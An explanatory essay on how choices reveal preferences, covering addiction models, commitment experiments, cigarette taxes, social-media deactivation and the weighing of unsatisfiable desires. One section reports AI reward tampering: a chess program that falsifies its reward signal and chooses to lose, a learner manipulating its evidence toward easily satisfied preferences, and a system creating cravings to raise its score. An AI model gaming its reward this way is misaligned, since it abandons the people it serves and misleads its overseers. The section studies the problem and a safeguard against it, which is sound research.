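Suppose the man knows on Tuesday that he can't get heroin until Friday, and we ask him in the meantime how much he wants it. If he is like the Orthodox smokers, he may say that he hardly craves it. This shows only that he has little desire for heroin while he expects none, not that a dose would do little for him.

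The price someone would pay is a poor measure of how much he wants a thing he believes he can't have. Suppose we ask a heroin user who believes he can't get the drug what he would pay for a dose tonight. If he thinks the offer is real, he no longer believes that heroin is unavailable, and his craving may come back before he names a price. If he thinks the offer is hypothetical, he has no reason to answer carefully. A price can measure how much someone gains from getting a thing when it is for sale, provided he judges the gain correctly.

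Stress is easier to measure here because the man doesn't have to make or imagine a choice. It is also closer to L, since it concerns how he is while he lacks heroin rather than what he would give up to get it. But no level of a stress hormone marks a neutral life, so we still have to choose a comparison. If his cortisol is higher on Tuesday than it was after his last dose, lacking heroin may be worse for him than having it. To find out whether lacking heroin is worse than never having wanted it, we would need his cortisol level from before the first injection.

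One of these measures can also rise while another falls or stays the same. Someone who fails to win a prize may pay more for it and enjoy it less, and a mink may scrabble at a closed door without any clear rise in its stress hormones. The man's craving as Friday approaches is probably the best guide to whether he will go out that day. His symptoms and stress on Tuesday are better evidence of whether he is suffering then than how desperately he searches when the dealer comes back.

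## What choices about future use reveal

Suppose that a week before the injection, someone had warned the man, told him what living with an addiction would be like, and let him pay to prevent it. He would have been comparing two ways of life, one with the addiction and one without. Once he is addicted, when he searches for heroin each evening, he is comparing only having it (H) with lacking it (L). A life in which he never wanted heroin (N) is no longer one of his options.

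Together, the two kinds of choice reveal more than either does alone. Say he would have paid at most 3 a day to prevent the addiction, expecting to find heroin on half his days, and that once addicted he would pay at most 10 for a dose. The average of H and L is then 3 below N, and H is 10 above L. If N is 0, H must be 2 and L must be −8. (This is the light-switch test from the forced-heroin model, and it too works only if he understands both lives and can choose between them.)

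Hardly anyone gets a warning like this, but people do decide whether to try a drug, and users sometimes try to make a drug harder for themselves to get. Economists disagree about what these decisions show, largely because they disagree about whether people who become addicted are following a plan.

### Choosing to become addicted

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that addictions are usually rational. In their model, people foresee how using something now will change them later, and they choose the pattern of use over time that gives them the highest total utility, giving less weight to later years. The model treats past use as a stock that grows with each dose and fades at a steady rate. If the drug is harmful, a larger stock lowers the user's utility but raises the value of the next dose.

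Suppose someone's utility for a year is 2c − 10S + 5cS, where c is 1 if he uses the drug that year and 0 if he doesn't, and the stock S runs from 0 for a new user to 1 for a long-term user.

| | Having the drug | Lacking it | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Long-term user | −3 | −10 | 7 |

The long-term user will put up with more than three times as much trouble as the new user to get the drug, yet he is worse off with it than the new user is without it. The drug has become worse for him even though he tries harder to get it, so his effort is not a measure of how good the drug is for him.

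The value difference can also grow because something has done a person good. If the year's utility is 2c + 3S + 5cS, having it is worth 10 to a long-term user and lacking it is worth 3, so the difference is again 7. Becker and Murphy think people can become addicted to jogging, music or religion in this way. They call a person potentially addicted to a good if using more of it now leads him to use more later. In the simplest version of their model, the condition for this is

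(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS

where α_cS is how much the stock raises the value of another dose, −α_SS is how quickly the effect of adding to the stock worsens as it grows, σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and δ is the rate at which the stock fades. Whether the stock makes the person's life better or worse doesn't enter into the condition, so we can't infer it from the fact that he seeks the good more and more.

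### Refusing to start and refusing to stop

The decision to start does depend on how the stock will affect him. For the harmful drug, suppose each year of use moves the stock a tenth of the way towards 1, and each year without it moves the stock a tenth of the way towards 0. Someone who starts and keeps using has five good years, but his yearly utility drops below 0 in the sixth and ends up near −3. The table gives the total utility of three plans for people who care about the future to different degrees. Never starting is worth 0.

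| Weight on each year relative to the one before | Start and carry on | Long-term user carries on | Long-term user stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.9 | −15.0 | −35.7 |
| 0.95 | −25.5 | −60.0 | −69.0 |
| 0.97 | −60.6 | −100.0 | −78.7 |

The person in the top row starts because he gives little weight to the bad years. The person in the bottom row wouldn't start, and would stop if he became a long-term user. The person in the middle row wouldn't start either, but if someone forced the drug on him for long enough, he would keep taking it for the rest of his life. He is perfectly rational throughout, and his utility function never changes. His refusal to start shows that he thinks a life with the drug is worse than one without it, which nobody could learn by watching him seek the drug later.

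For him the turning point is a stock of about 0.74, which takes 13 years of steady use to build. He does best to stop at once if his stock is below that, and never to stop if it is above. Becker and Murphy use such turning points to explain why people end strong addictions abruptly. If he is going to use little of the drug in future, a dose now is worth less to him, so once he decides to quit he has no reason to taper off. Becker and Murphy also use turning points to explain how a temporary event can have permanent effects. A soldier under extreme stress may use heroin long enough to pass the turning point, then carry on after the stress has ended. They note that most American soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam gave up drugs after they came home, but many did not.

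### Evidence that people look ahead

If smokers look ahead, news of distant harm should change how much they smoke now. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking was published in 1964, the new health information had cut cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although the worst effects on their health were decades away.

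The model also predicts that a permanent price rise will reduce smoking a little at first and then more as smokers' stocks of past consumption run down. Becker and Murphy report that a 10 per cent rise lowers cigarette consumption by about 6 per cent in the long run. Smokers who know a rise is coming should cut down before it arrives, since smoking now will make them want more cigarettes when cigarettes cost more. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, found that earlier evidence for this prediction was very fragile. It then tested the prediction using tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought into force, and found that smoking did fall in advance. However, Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

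But people can look ahead without sticking to their plans. A smoker may cut down because she knows cigarettes will soon cost more, and still smoke more next month than she now wants to. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) point out in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* that the test with announced taxes rules out only the possibility that smokers ignore the future altogether.

Critics say the model leaves out people who keep making resolutions, breaking them and regretting it. *Neuroeconomic Perspectives on the Potent but Inconsistent Motivations Characteristic of Addiction* (Melrose, Hsu and Monterosso, 2015) describes this pattern and quotes the economist Gordon Winston, who mocked an earlier version of the theory for describing a happy addict who stops without effort whenever he thinks he should. Becker and Murphy reply that their addicts are often unhappy, since many people start using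 a drug after a divorce or a death, but would be even unhappier without it. On their view, a smoker who says he wants to quit and can't is like a single person who says he wants to marry and can't. Each means that he will quit or marry once he finds a way to make the benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks.

That reply is reasonable for someone still looking for a less painful way to quit, but it doesn't explain why anyone would pay to make a later cigarette more expensive. A consistent planner who wants to smoke less tomorrow will smoke less tomorrow, so he gains nothing by penalising himself for smoking.

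### Why someone might want fewer options

The psychiatrist George Ainslie and others trace the wish for fewer options to the hyperbolic discounting described earlier, which makes people change their minds. Melrose and colleagues give the example of choosing between $15 in ten weeks and $20 in eleven. Many people choose the $20, but after ten weeks they would rather have $15 immediately than wait another week. If an amount t weeks away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5t), the $15 and the $20 are worth $2.50 and $3.08 at the start, but $15 and $13.33 ten weeks later. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, however impatient the person is.

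Economists often use a simpler version, in which everything later than the present is multiplied by an extra weight, β, that is less than 1. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 10 units of pleasure when he smokes it and does 14 units of harm later, and β is 0.6. Today, he values tomorrow's cigarette at 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 14 = −2.4, so he would rather not smoke it. When tomorrow comes, he values it at 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6, so he smokes it. If he foresees this, he will give up as much as 2.4 units of pleasure today to prevent it, but if he is naive, as in the earlier example of the gym, he sees no need to.

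Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain why a person might want fewer options without assuming that he will change his mind. In their theory, he ranks sets of options, and a tempting option can make a set worse even if he never takes it. Each option x has a value u(x) and a temptation v(x). The value of a set is the highest u + v among its options minus the highest v. Suppose staying sober has u = 10 and v = 0, while drinking has u = 6 and v = 3. An evening with no alcohol in the house is worth 10. If there is a bottle, he still stays sober, because 10 is more than 9, but the evening is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. He would give up as much as 3 units of value to be rid of a bottle that he isn't going to open. Someone watching him would see no seeking and might conclude that the bottle made no difference to him.

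Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a third explanation. In their model, a cue such as a street corner or the smell of smoke can put a person into a "hot" state, where he takes the drug whether or not it is what he wants. In a "cold" state he chooses sensibly, including how much to expose himself to the cues.

These theories therefore disagree about which of a person's choices show what he really prefers.

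| Theory | Real preference | What using the drug tonight shows | Will he pay to lose the option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | His plan for his whole life | A dose is worth its price and later harm | No |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Usually, what he prefers from a distance | A dose is worth it if he gives later harm too little weight | Yes, if he foresees the change |
| Temptation | His ranking of sets of options | Giving in is better than the effort of resisting | Yes, even if he would resist |
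| Cue-triggered use | What he chooses in the cold state | Possibly nothing | Yes, by avoiding cues |

The second row includes the word "usually" because economists treat the distant view as the real one, but Ainslie does not. He describes a person's short-term and long-term interests as bargaining with each other, with no separate self to decide between them.

### Drivers who paid to stay sober

Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, tested whether people would give up money to make their own drinking more expensive. He recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, for a three-week study in 2014. Only men who drank the equivalent of roughly three to nine standard drinks a day qualified, and they typically earned about 300 rupees ($5) a day. Each evening they visited an office, took a breath test and were paid.

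One group got 90 rupees a visit, drunk or sober. Another got 60 rupees a visit if they had been drinking and 120 if they were completely sober. A third group tried these sobriety payments for three days, then chose whether to keep them for the next six study days or take a fixed payment instead. Each man made this choice three times, with fixed payments of 90, 120 and 150 rupees, and Schilbach applied one of the three choices, picked at random.

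A man who expected to be sober more than half the time would earn more from the sobriety payments than from a fixed 90 rupees, so choosing them doesn't show that he wanted to bind himself. A fixed 120 rupees is at least as much as the sobriety payments on any day, yet about half the men turned it down. About a third turned down 150 rupees, giving up 30 rupees on each day they came sober and 90 on each day they didn't, or between 10 and 30 per cent of a day's earnings.

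A rational addict would have taken the 150 rupees and stayed sober if he liked. To rule out misunderstanding, Schilbach's staff checked that the men knew what they stood to lose. The men also kept choosing the sobriety payments in later weeks, after they had seen the results. Some may have wanted to look good in front of the staff, but they had to give up money to do so, and in most similar studies few people have been willing to pay for a commitment.

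The payments mostly led the men to drink later in the evening. Men offered them were 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober than men on fixed pay. They also reported about one drink fewer before the visit, while men on fixed pay reported just under three. But their total drinking fell by only about 0.3 drinks a day, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They saved about 50 per cent more money at the office than men on fixed pay.

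So we shouldn't conclude that these men would have preferred a life without alcohol. They paid for a reason not to drink during the day, and they may have valued drinking at night as much as ever. Even a choice made in advance shows only how someone ranks the options on offer, and these men weren't offered a life in which they had never wanted to drink.

### Smokers who risked their own savings

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer smokers a savings account whose balance they could lose. Smokers opened the account with at least 50 pesos (about $1) and could add money for six months but not withdraw any. If they then passed a urine test for nicotine, they got all their money back, without interest. If they failed or missed the test, the bank gave it all to charity.

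Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed up. On average they put in 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income and roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months. The researchers tested everyone again after a year, with little warning and no money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, including the large majority who turned it down, were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who hadn't. In the comparison group, only about 9 to 15 per cent had stopped smoking, so this is a large effect. (Karlan was president of a company that offers similar contracts online, and Zinman advised it.)

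The 11 per cent gave good evidence that they wanted to stop, but 66 per cent of them failed the six-month test and lost their money. Some had probably overestimated their willpower. Others may have known they were likely to fail and thought a serious attempt was worth the risk. Those who failed had put in less than those who passed, which limited their losses.

The refusals are much harder to interpret. Suppose a smoker values quitting at V dollars, the contract would raise her chance of quitting from p to q, and she would lose her deposit of D dollars if she failed. She gains by signing if (q − p)V is more than (1 − q)D. With a deposit of $11 and a chance that rises from 0.1 to 0.4, she should sign if quitting is worth more than $22 to her. But even if quitting were worth thousands of dollars to her, she would refuse if she were sure she would quit anyway, because the contract would add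 nothing. She would also refuse if she were sure she would fail, because she would only lose her deposit.

Many smokers do seem to expect wrongly that they will quit. Gruber and Mullainathan cite a survey in which 56 per cent of American high-school seniors who smoked said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who had expected to quit were still smoking five years later, compared with 72 per cent of those who hadn't.

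Even a small charge can also deter people from restricting their own later options. In an experiment with students that Schilbach describes, 59 per cent chose to do so when it was free, but only 9 per cent when it cost 25 cents. Others may be able to restrain themselves without paying. Ainslie suggests that people make personal rules, under which they treat giving in once as giving in every time. With the hyperbolic weights above, someone offered $15 now or $20 next week takes the $15. If she has to make the same choice for ten weeks in a row and treats today's decision as settling them all, the smaller payments are worth $60.60 to her now and the larger ones $64.10, so she waits each time. She therefore has no need to pay for a restriction, even though she has a problem with self-control.

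### Taxes and reported happiness

A cigarette tax acts as a commitment that smokers don't have to choose for themselves. If they are consistent planners, it can only hurt them, since anyone who wanted to smoke less could already have done so without the tax. If they discount hyperbolically, it may help. If a tax lowers the value of a cigarette by 2 for the smoker who gets 10 units of pleasure from it, smoking today is worth 8 − 8.4 = −0.4, so he doesn't smoke. He loses the 1.6 he would have gained from today's cigarette, but by his present reckoning he gains 2.4 for each later cigarette the tax prevents. A smoker who gets 12 units of pleasure also wishes he would stop, but he will keep smoking and pay the tax, so it only makes him worse off.

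Under either theory, smoking falls when cigarette taxes rise, so sales figures can't show whether smokers benefit. Gruber and Mullainathan used reported happiness instead, matching taxes in American states and Canadian provinces to years of national surveys that asked people how happy they were. The Canadian sample was 100,663 people interviewed between 1985 and 1998, who rated their happiness on a four-point scale, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Gruber & Mullainathan (2006)*. Taxes often change at the same time as other things that affect a whole state, so the researchers compared people who were likely to smoke, given their characteristics, with people who were unlikely to.

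In both countries, likely smokers became happier relative to other people when cigarette taxes rose. The 2005 version, *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier*, describes the American evidence.

This is some of the most direct evidence about levels, because it doesn't rely on what people choose. It also counts against more than one theory. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, people in the hot state don't respond to price, so a tax just takes their money. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a higher price doesn't make a cigarette less tempting if the smoker can still afford it.

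But there are reasons for caution. Gruber and Mullainathan call the effects surprisingly large, and people's answers to questions about happiness shift with their mood and the preceding question. A rational addict might also report being happier after a tax. The impatient person in the top row of the earlier table chooses to start using the drug and ends up near −3. If a tax had stopped him from starting, he would be at 0 in those later years and would report being happier in a survey, even though the tax made his chosen plan worse at the outset. Gruber and Mullainathan considered this explanation and the possibility that people were happier because family members smoked less, and concluded that neither fitted their results.

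### Leaving alone and leaving together

Going without something is sometimes bad because other people have it. In an experiment published in 2025, Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked what the students would pay, or need to receive, for everyone to deactivate together.

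According to a 2023 working paper on the experiment, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave the app while others stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. We can call the value of using the app while others use it H, the value of going without it while others use it L, and the value of nobody using it N. If we set N at 0, then H is −$28 and L is −$87 for TikTok, and H is −$10 and L is −$57 for Instagram.

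By their own account, these students would be better off if TikTok disappeared. Asking them only about quitting alone would miss this and suggest that the app was worth $59 a month to them. That figure is right for H − L, and the students are behaving sensibly when they keep opening the app. They can be in this position without being dependent on the app or having a problem with self-control, because being the only one without it is enough to make L low.

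Students without accounts gave a direct estimate of how bad that is. On average, they would have paid $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram. But some of them, like some of the users, may have been thinking of their friends' good rather than their own. A month in which everyone has left is also hard to picture, and four weeks may be too short for people to find other ways to spend time together.

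### Whose view should count

When a driver in Chennai chooses the sobriety payments in the evening, he is overruling the preference he will have the next afternoon, when he wants a drink. If we could ask him then, he might pay to reverse the choice. The more a driver had drunk when he chose, the less likely he was to choose the sobriety payments. Schilbach notes that alcohol might have affected the choice directly, or that the men who came sober might have been those for whom the payments worked. If drinking did change their choices, the experiment would have found less demand for commitment if the men had chosen later at night.

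One argument for the earlier preference is that the person holds it for longer. On every day before Friday, the hyperbolic smoker prefers not to smoke on Friday, and he changes his mind only when Friday comes. But Friday is also the day he has to go without, and it isn't obvious that the earlier preference should prevail because he held it on more days. He may hold it consistently when calm because he consistently underestimates how unpleasant going without will be.

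Experience is a better reason to trust some of these choices. The average driver in Chennai had been drinking for more than ten years, much of that time almost daily, so he knew what it was like both to drink and to want a drink. Drivers who had experienced the commitment, by receiving the sobriety payments throughout the study, were also about 14 percentage points more likely than those on fixed pay to choose the payments over 150 rupees at the end. A teenager deciding whether to try heroin has no comparable knowledge of what it is like to be addicted.

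The earlier view isn't always the more prudent one, either. The impatient person in the table chooses addiction in advance, knowing exactly what will happen, and after the first five years he is worse off than if he had never started. He may well wish he had chosen differently, even though he would still rather carry on than stop. If his older self is right, a choice made before the wanting begins isn't always the one that counts.

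The man with the heroin habit never got to make such a choice, and his doctor can't now ask the person he was before the injection. She can ask him whether he wants treatment, first while he is craving, then just after a dose, and then after a few weeks in a clinic. If he gives the same answer each time, she has good reason to follow it. If his answers differ, she will have to decide which one to act on, and she can't settle that by asking how much he would pay for each outcome.

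## Preferences that cannot be satisfied

If the doctor asks the man what he wants, he may say he wishes he had never been injected. He may want this more than he wants heroin or a cure, but he can't act on a wish about the past. Someone who watched him for years would see him look for heroin, food and company, but couldn't tell from this how much the wish mattered to him.

### Outcomes that no action affects

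Suppose A and B want the same things, except that A would also like the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. Each of them values an ice cream at 1, and A values an odd number of stars at 99. Let p be the probability that the number is odd. A's expected utility is 99p + 1 if she has an ice cream and 99p if she doesn't, so an ice cream adds 1 to her expected utility, as it does to B's. A would make the same choices if she valued an odd number of stars at 99 million, or if she hated the idea of an odd number.

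If an outcome has a probability of 0 whatever someone does, as with the man's wish about the past, its utility has no effect on their choices, because any finite number multiplied by 0 is 0. If the probability is between 0 and 1, as with the stars, the utility has no effect only if A values the stars and the ice cream separately. An ice cream might instead be worth 2 to her if the number of stars is odd and nothing if it is even. What she will pay for one then depends on p, but the price still shows only what ice cream adds in each case. In the same way, the woman's insurance showed only what money would add if she were disabled.

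Betting doesn't help either. Suppose A can choose between getting an ice cream if the number is odd and getting one if it is even. She will choose whichever she thinks more likely, so we learn about p but not about the 99. Her preference also gives her no reason to pay an astronomer to count the stars, since no answer would change what she does. If she pays anyway, she is probably curious or hopes to stop wondering.

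An observer could learn more if A had even a little influence over the number of stars. Suppose she refuses to give up an ice cream to raise the probability of an odd number by one in a thousand. Odd stars are then worth less than 1,000 ice creams to her. If the increase is only one in a million, her refusal shows only that they are worth less than a million. The limit rises as her influence shrinks, and if she has no influence, there is no limit. With a machine that could count the stars and destroy one if necessary, she could raise the probability from a half to 1, and she would give up as many as 49 ice creams to use it.

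We might deny that A has a real preference if it makes no difference to anything she does. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* discusses Galen Strawson's contrary view that desires are separable from dispositions to act. One could answer Strawson that A does have a disposition, since she would make the number odd if she could. But Milligan points out that if we allow conditions that broad, anyone with a desire will automatically have a matching disposition. Such a disposition would be no use to an observer, who never sees the condition met. A can still tell us about her wish, but she can call it very strong as easily as she can call it weak.

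### Why someone might pursue the impossible

In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can use only a ruler and compasses to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Amateurs kept trying. Suppose a retired engineer spends every evening on the problem.

He may not have heard of the proof, or may not believe it. His effort then shows something about how much he wants to succeed, as the man's nightly searches for heroin do, provided we know how likely he thinks success is. If this explanation is right, we would expect him to stop once he understands the proof.

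Or he may enjoy the work. Then his reward is the evenings he spends on it, which he gets every day, so success might be worth nothing to him. We would expect him to carry on after accepting the proof, or to switch happily to another problem that is just as absorbing. But some activities are enjoyable only while we are trying to succeed at them, and a chess player who doesn't care whether she wins may have a dull game. If the engineer's work is like that, the proof could spoil his evenings, and he would stop for that reason. We can distinguish the explanations before he sees the proof by offering him an envelope that he believes contains somebody else's solution. We would expect him to open it if he wants the construction and to leave it sealed if he wants the evenings.

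A third possibility is that the behaviour isn't aimed at the impossible thing. A widow who lays a place at the table for her dead husband may do it from habit or grief, without expecting him or enjoying it. If she were trying to have dinner with him, she would also take other necessary steps, such as leaving the door unlocked. Laying the place is good evidence that she misses him. But she isn't weighing the effort against a chance of his return, so we can't use it to calculate how much she would value having him back.

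The man who still goes to the corner after his dealer has left town could be doing any of these. To find out which, we could tell him that the dealer has gone for good, offer him company somewhere else, or check whether he brings money.

### Too little, impossible and guaranteed

People sometimes call an addict's craving unsatisfiable when they mean that he wants more than there is. If he wants two grams of heroin a day and the supply is one, his preference is partly satisfied, and what he gives up for each part of the gram helps show how much that part is worth to him. But he would take the whole gram whether a second was worth 1, 10, or 1,000 to him. An observer could learn more about the second gram's value by obtaining more heroin and seeing what he gives up for it, whereas no increase in supply would help in the engineer's case.

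A preference can also be impossible to frustrate. Suppose a woman wants light to travel faster than 100 metres per second. It travels at about 300 million metres per second in empty space, so she has what she wants whatever anyone does. This adds the same amount to the value of all her options, so it doesn't affect her choices, just as an impossible wish wouldn't. Two people could therefore behave identically even though one always has what she most wants and the other never will.

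### Why a system might favour guaranteed preferences

Suppose an AI system infers what people want and scores itself by how fully it satisfies those wants. If it concluded that people want the speed of light to be what it already is, it would get a perfect score for doing nothing. A system that reasons correctly can't choose to believe this, but it may be able to influence the evidence about what people want.

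*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that assigns probability two-thirds to a utility function on which losing scores −1, and one-third to a function on which losing scores 1. A neutral position scores 0 on both. The program learns which function is right from a reward signal, which it can tamper with. If it doesn't tamper with the signal, losing has an expected score of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it chooses the neutral position. If it loses and also fixes the signal at 1, it will become certain that the second function is right, because only that function gives 1 for a loss. The program therefore calculates a score of 1 for this plan and chooses to lose.

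Everitt and Hutter warn that inverse reinforcement learning carries the same risk, because the learner may manipulate its data to arrive at a utility function that is easier to satisfy. The easiest preference to satisfy is one that nothing can frustrate. If a system could arrange to see evidence that people cared only about the speed of light, which nothing can change, it could give itself the highest score while ignoring them.

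Everitt and Hutter propose allowing an action only if the system expects each possible reward after it with the same probability that its current beliefs about the utility function imply. Fixing the signal at 1 breaks this rule because it makes a reward of 1 certain even after a loss, when the program's beliefs give that reward a probability of only one third. The rule still lets the system learn. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you that there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should. In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose to falsify its signal, while an agent bound by the rule could choose only honest signals under most settings. The analysis covers a single action, and they leave longer sequences to later work.

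This rule wouldn't protect the man in the heroin model. The AI in that model is already certain of one compound utility function, so injecting him with heroin doesn't change its beliefs about what he wants.

A designer might instead score the system only on the improvement it makes. The system would then get no credit for the speed of light, which would have been the same without it. But it would score well by creating a craving and supplying the drug, since the man's preference would go from frustrated to satisfied every day. Under either scoring method, the system can raise its score by choosing which preferences it has to satisfy.

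### Putting A and B on one scale

Suppose we have one ice cream and must give it to A or B. Their choices don't fix the unit of either person's utility, so we need a normalisation to compare their utilities. The paper *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* studies several, as does Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Both are mainly about comparing moral theories, which raises the same formal problem as comparing people.

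The simplest rule divides each person's utilities by their range, the best minus the worst. Another divides by the best minus the average, where the average is what the person could expect if someone picked a policy at random. A third divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the utilities spread around their average, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. The third has no similar interpretation, but *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* explains the first two as what someone would give up to take control of decisions: the range if an enemy would otherwise always pick the worst policy, and the best minus the average if someone would otherwise pick at random.

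The results for A and B depend on which outcomes we include. If we include every conceivable outcome, A has four, worth 0, 1, 99 and 100, which are equally likely in the table. If we include only outcomes that somebody can bring about, we leave out the stars, and A has two outcomes whose values differ by 1.

| Rule | A's ice cream, all conceivable outcomes | A's ice cream, achievable outcomes | B's ice cream, either way |
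|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Best against random | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |

For these two people, which outcomes we include matters far more than which rule we use. If we include all conceivable outcomes, B's ice cream counts for about a hundred times as much as A's under every rule, so we should give B a 2 per cent chance of an ice cream rather than give A one for certain. If we include only achievable outcomes, the two ice creams count equally.

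The rules give different results when good and bad options are unevenly spread. Suppose C values 99 of 100 options at 1 and the other at 0, while D values one at 1 and the other 99 at 0. Dividing by range or variance gives C and D equal weight. But a random choice already gives C nearly everything he wants, so his best option is only 0.01 above his average, while D's is 0.99 above hers. Dividing by these differences gives C 99 times D's weight. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects this last rule for that reason, though Armstrong finds it the most appealing because an agent's job is to do better than chance.

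Range has the opposite fault, because it depends only on the extremes. The paper imagines Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best world contains ten billion happy lives and whose worst contains ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, a single lie counts for so much that she shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

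The paper favours variance because it gives each theory equal influence on a decision. A theory that rates every option the same has no influence, and the paper measures a theory's influence by how far its ratings are from being all equal. On the usual measure of distance, theories with the same standard deviation are equally far from that point.

Armstrong objects that irrelevant facts can change the result. Suppose the light of a distant star is equally likely to look slightly red or slightly blue, and nobody cares which. A person can then follow the policy of having ice cream only if the light is red, or only if it is blue, and each policy has an expected value of 0.5. Adding these policies lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.35, so an ice cream counts for 2.8 instead of 2. If the star is visible only on clear nights, people with something at stake on clear nights gain influence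 relative to those with something at stake on cloudy nights. Range and best against random don't have this problem.

### Which outcomes should set the scale

Armstrong leaves out any utility function that no policy can change, and the same reasoning would leave out A's wish about the stars. It seems unfair to give A less ice cream because of a wish that nobody could grant her. Doing so would also give her a reason to hide the wish or get rid of it. We also have no evidence from her behaviour that odd stars are worth 99 to her, so we would have to base the scale on whatever she chose to tell us.

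On the other side, B may have more at stake, because ice cream is all that B cares about and a hundredth of what A cares about. But this assumes that A and B care equally in total. If they value ice cream equally on a shared scale, as the example first suggested, then it matters equally to both, and A also cares about something else.

A better argument for a wide scale is that a narrow one treats every choice as equally important to everyone. Suppose A would quite like the last glass of orange juice, and the diabetic man next to her needs it because his blood sugar is dangerously low. If we scale over today's options, getting the juice counts as 1 for each of them.

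Narrow scaling can also rank options in a cycle. Suppose three friends are buying a tub of ice cream to share. One ranks vanilla above lemon above mint, another lemon above mint above vanilla, and the third mint above vanilla above lemon. If the shop has only two flavours, all three rules give each friend's preference the same weight, so the majority wins. The friends should therefore buy vanilla rather than lemon, lemon rather than mint, and mint rather than vanilla. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that every method of this kind produces such cycles when it scales each choice separately.

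The paper recommends scaling over all the choices a person might face, weighted by how likely each one was at the outset, rather than over everything conceivable. This seems the most sensible approach for A and B. Hardly anyone will ever get to choose how many stars there are, so A's wish would have almost no effect on the scale, while the diabetic man's need for juice would stand out against his milder wants. However, the paper acknowledges that the method would be hard to use, because we would often have little idea where a given option falls among the others.

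One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested making a dollar worth the same to everyone. This avoids far-fetched outcomes, and A and B would count equally if they would pay the same for an ice cream. But if a dollar is worth only 0.001 to a monk, scaling that up to 1 would make everything else he wants count a thousand times as much. The commenter recognised the problem and suggested using a small share of everything people own instead of money.

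### Whether an unsatisfiable desire makes a life worse

If A's wish keeps her awake at night, it makes her life worse in an ordinary way. But suppose she rarely thinks about it and never learns the number. Whether she is worse off if the number is even depends on what makes a life go well. According to one family of theories, a life goes well when you get what you want. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, describes four rules such a theory could use to add up a person's desires. The table applies them to a life in which satisfied desires have a total strength of 20 and frustrated ones a total of 5, then adds a new desire of strength 10.

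| Rule | What it counts | Before | With a satisfied desire added | With an impossible desire added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Satisfied desires | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Differentialism | Satisfied minus frustrated desires | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Proportionalism | Satisfied share of all desires | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Antifrustrationism | Frustrated desires, as a loss | −5 | −5 | −15 |

An impossible desire does no harm under totalism and makes the life worse under the other three rules. The rules differ in where they set zero. For a single desire of strength 10, totalism puts having the thing at 10 and lacking it at 0, while antifrustrationism puts them at 0 and −10. The man's search for heroin can be read either way. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what the corresponding bad is if satisfying a desire is good. Nobody can answer that by watching what people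 pursue.

Parfit's addictive drug is a problem for rules on which extra satisfied desires improve a life. Suppose the person in the table also has a desire of strength 2 not to be addicted, and then acquires a strong desire for the drug each morning, with ample supplies. Their life's score rises from 22 to 30 under totalism and from 17 to 23 under differentialism. Parfit anticipated the objection that the addict regrets the addiction, but argued that the regret would probably be much weaker than the morning desires, since the only drawbacks are carrying the drug and disliking the thought of being addicted.

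A defender of totalism can reply that the morning desire is the wrong kind of desire. Hemmerich reports that Heathwood distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to bring it about, and counts only the attractions towards well-being. If the addict is merely disposed to inject, the injections add nothing to the addict's well-being. But Parfit described the desire as extremely strong and said little about its character, so we can also imagine an addict who is genuinely attracted to the drug.

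The reply works less well for desires that are satisfied from the start, like the one about the speed of light. Hemmerich says he genuinely desires that e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, because the equation is beautiful, but doubts that forming this desire made him better off. Parfit's solution, which counts only preferences about one's life as a whole or a large part of it, doesn't remove the problem. Hemmerich imagines Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70, then others to live past 65, 60 and 55. These are all preferences about her life as a whole, and it is hard to believe that forming each one makes her better off.

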